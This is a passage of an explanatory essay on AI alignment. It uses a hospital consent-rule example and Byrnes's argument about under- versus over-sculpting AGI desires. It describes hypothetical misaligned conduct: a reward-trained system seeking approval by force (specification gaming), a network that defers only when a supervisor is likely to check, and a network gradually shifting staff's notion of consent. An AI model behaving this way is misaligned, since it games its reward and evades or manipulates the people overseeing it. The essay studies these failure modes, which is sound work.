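The hospital might avoid listing the rules in advance by letting the system keep learning from feedback, but Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that this creates a dilemma. The argument is about a hypothetical brain-like AI with separate processes for learning facts and learning desires. In people, for example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda adds a belief without changing what they want, while trying a new activity and enjoying it creates a new desire.

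If rewards keep updating the system's desires indefinitely, those desires will fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. A system rewarded for positive human feedback could end up wanting to get it by force, for example by kidnapping people's families. Researchers call this specification gaming.

If the updates stop, the system keeps whatever desires it has then. Those desires may depend on the order in which it learned things, its inductive bias and even its random seed. Byrnes considers this a minor danger compared with concept extrapolation. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith might fit some of an AI's associations with "flourishing" but not others. Without human moral reactions to consult, the AI might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

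Stopping at the right moment would solve the problem if the system learned the intended concept before it learned the reward's mistakes, but Byrnes expects the opposite order for honesty. A commenter on the essay adds that a system can have both problems at once, so a compromise between them may not be enough.

Byrnes has no full solution but suggests that selective updating could help. In Byrnes's account of human compassion, people learn to recognize others' feelings mainly when those others are present, and experiences in their absence don't undo that learning. A hospital could copy this by updating its network only on cases where someone had told the patient the full facts and asked for their view. If it also counted a lack of complaint as approval, every misled patient who never learned the truth would reinforce the "said yes" rule.

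Byrnes considers today's language models basically fine, mainly because they imitate human writing, but he expects reinforcement learning to become more influential. The hospital already faces a mild form of the dilemma. It can keep training the network on feedback that surgeons may learn to manipulate, or it can freeze a network whose rule nobody has checked on new kinds of patient. Even selective updating needs a rule about which feedback to trust, and "told the patient the full facts" can be interpreted in several ways.

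### Does the regress ever end?

Every remedy has the same difficulty, because answers, reasons and caution rules are all finite and people have to extend them to new cases. "The patient didn't consent because the surgeon lied" settles the original case of the misled patient, but it leaves open the case of a surgeon who was too optimistic, or one who left out a very rare risk. "Refer unusual cases to a doctor" requires a rule for what counts as unusual.

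Training a system to defer does not avoid this problem. A network that always refers difficult cases during training might have learned to refer them whenever the rules disagree, or only when a supervisor is likely to check.

A regress is vicious if nobody can complete one step without first completing the next. This one isn't, because the hospital can use the word "lied" without a full rule for applying it. It only needs verdicts on the patients who actually arrive, and people can often agree on those while disagreeing about more remote cases. Courts have similarly applied laws for centuries without anyone fully interpreting them.

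Each round can also make measurable progress. The hospital's three conditions can combine in eight ways, and the past records cover only two of them. Six more verdicts would settle any rule that depends on those three conditions alone. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a more general result. Suppose the correct rule depends on only a few features, and the combinations of those features in new cases also appeared often enough in training. Then, given enough examples, a rule that uses equally few features and fits the training data as well as possible will probably do well on the new cases, even if everything else about them has changed.

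This is a reason for optimism if consent depends on a few conditions that people can name. If it also depends on whether the patient's family applied pressure, there are 16 combinations, and each further yes/no condition doubles the number. New technology can add conditions that no one has thought of. A reason can also create more disagreement than it removes. The staff might agree that consent must be "genuine" and then find that they each mean something different by the word.

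The hospital could track its progress by measuring the share of incoming patients on whom its candidate rules disagree. If that share fell from 5% to 1% after a round of questions, the regress would be doing little harm in practice. If it rose, the new reasons would be making things worse. The measure would miss any extension that none of the network's heads had found, so the engineers would need to keep looking for new extensions.

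Agreement could also grow for a bad reason, if the staff were gradually adopting the network's verdicts. To detect this, the hospital could ask a second group, who never see those verdicts, to judge a sample of the same patients. If the second group increasingly disagreed with the staff while the staff and the network came to agree, the network would probably be changing the staff's idea of consent.
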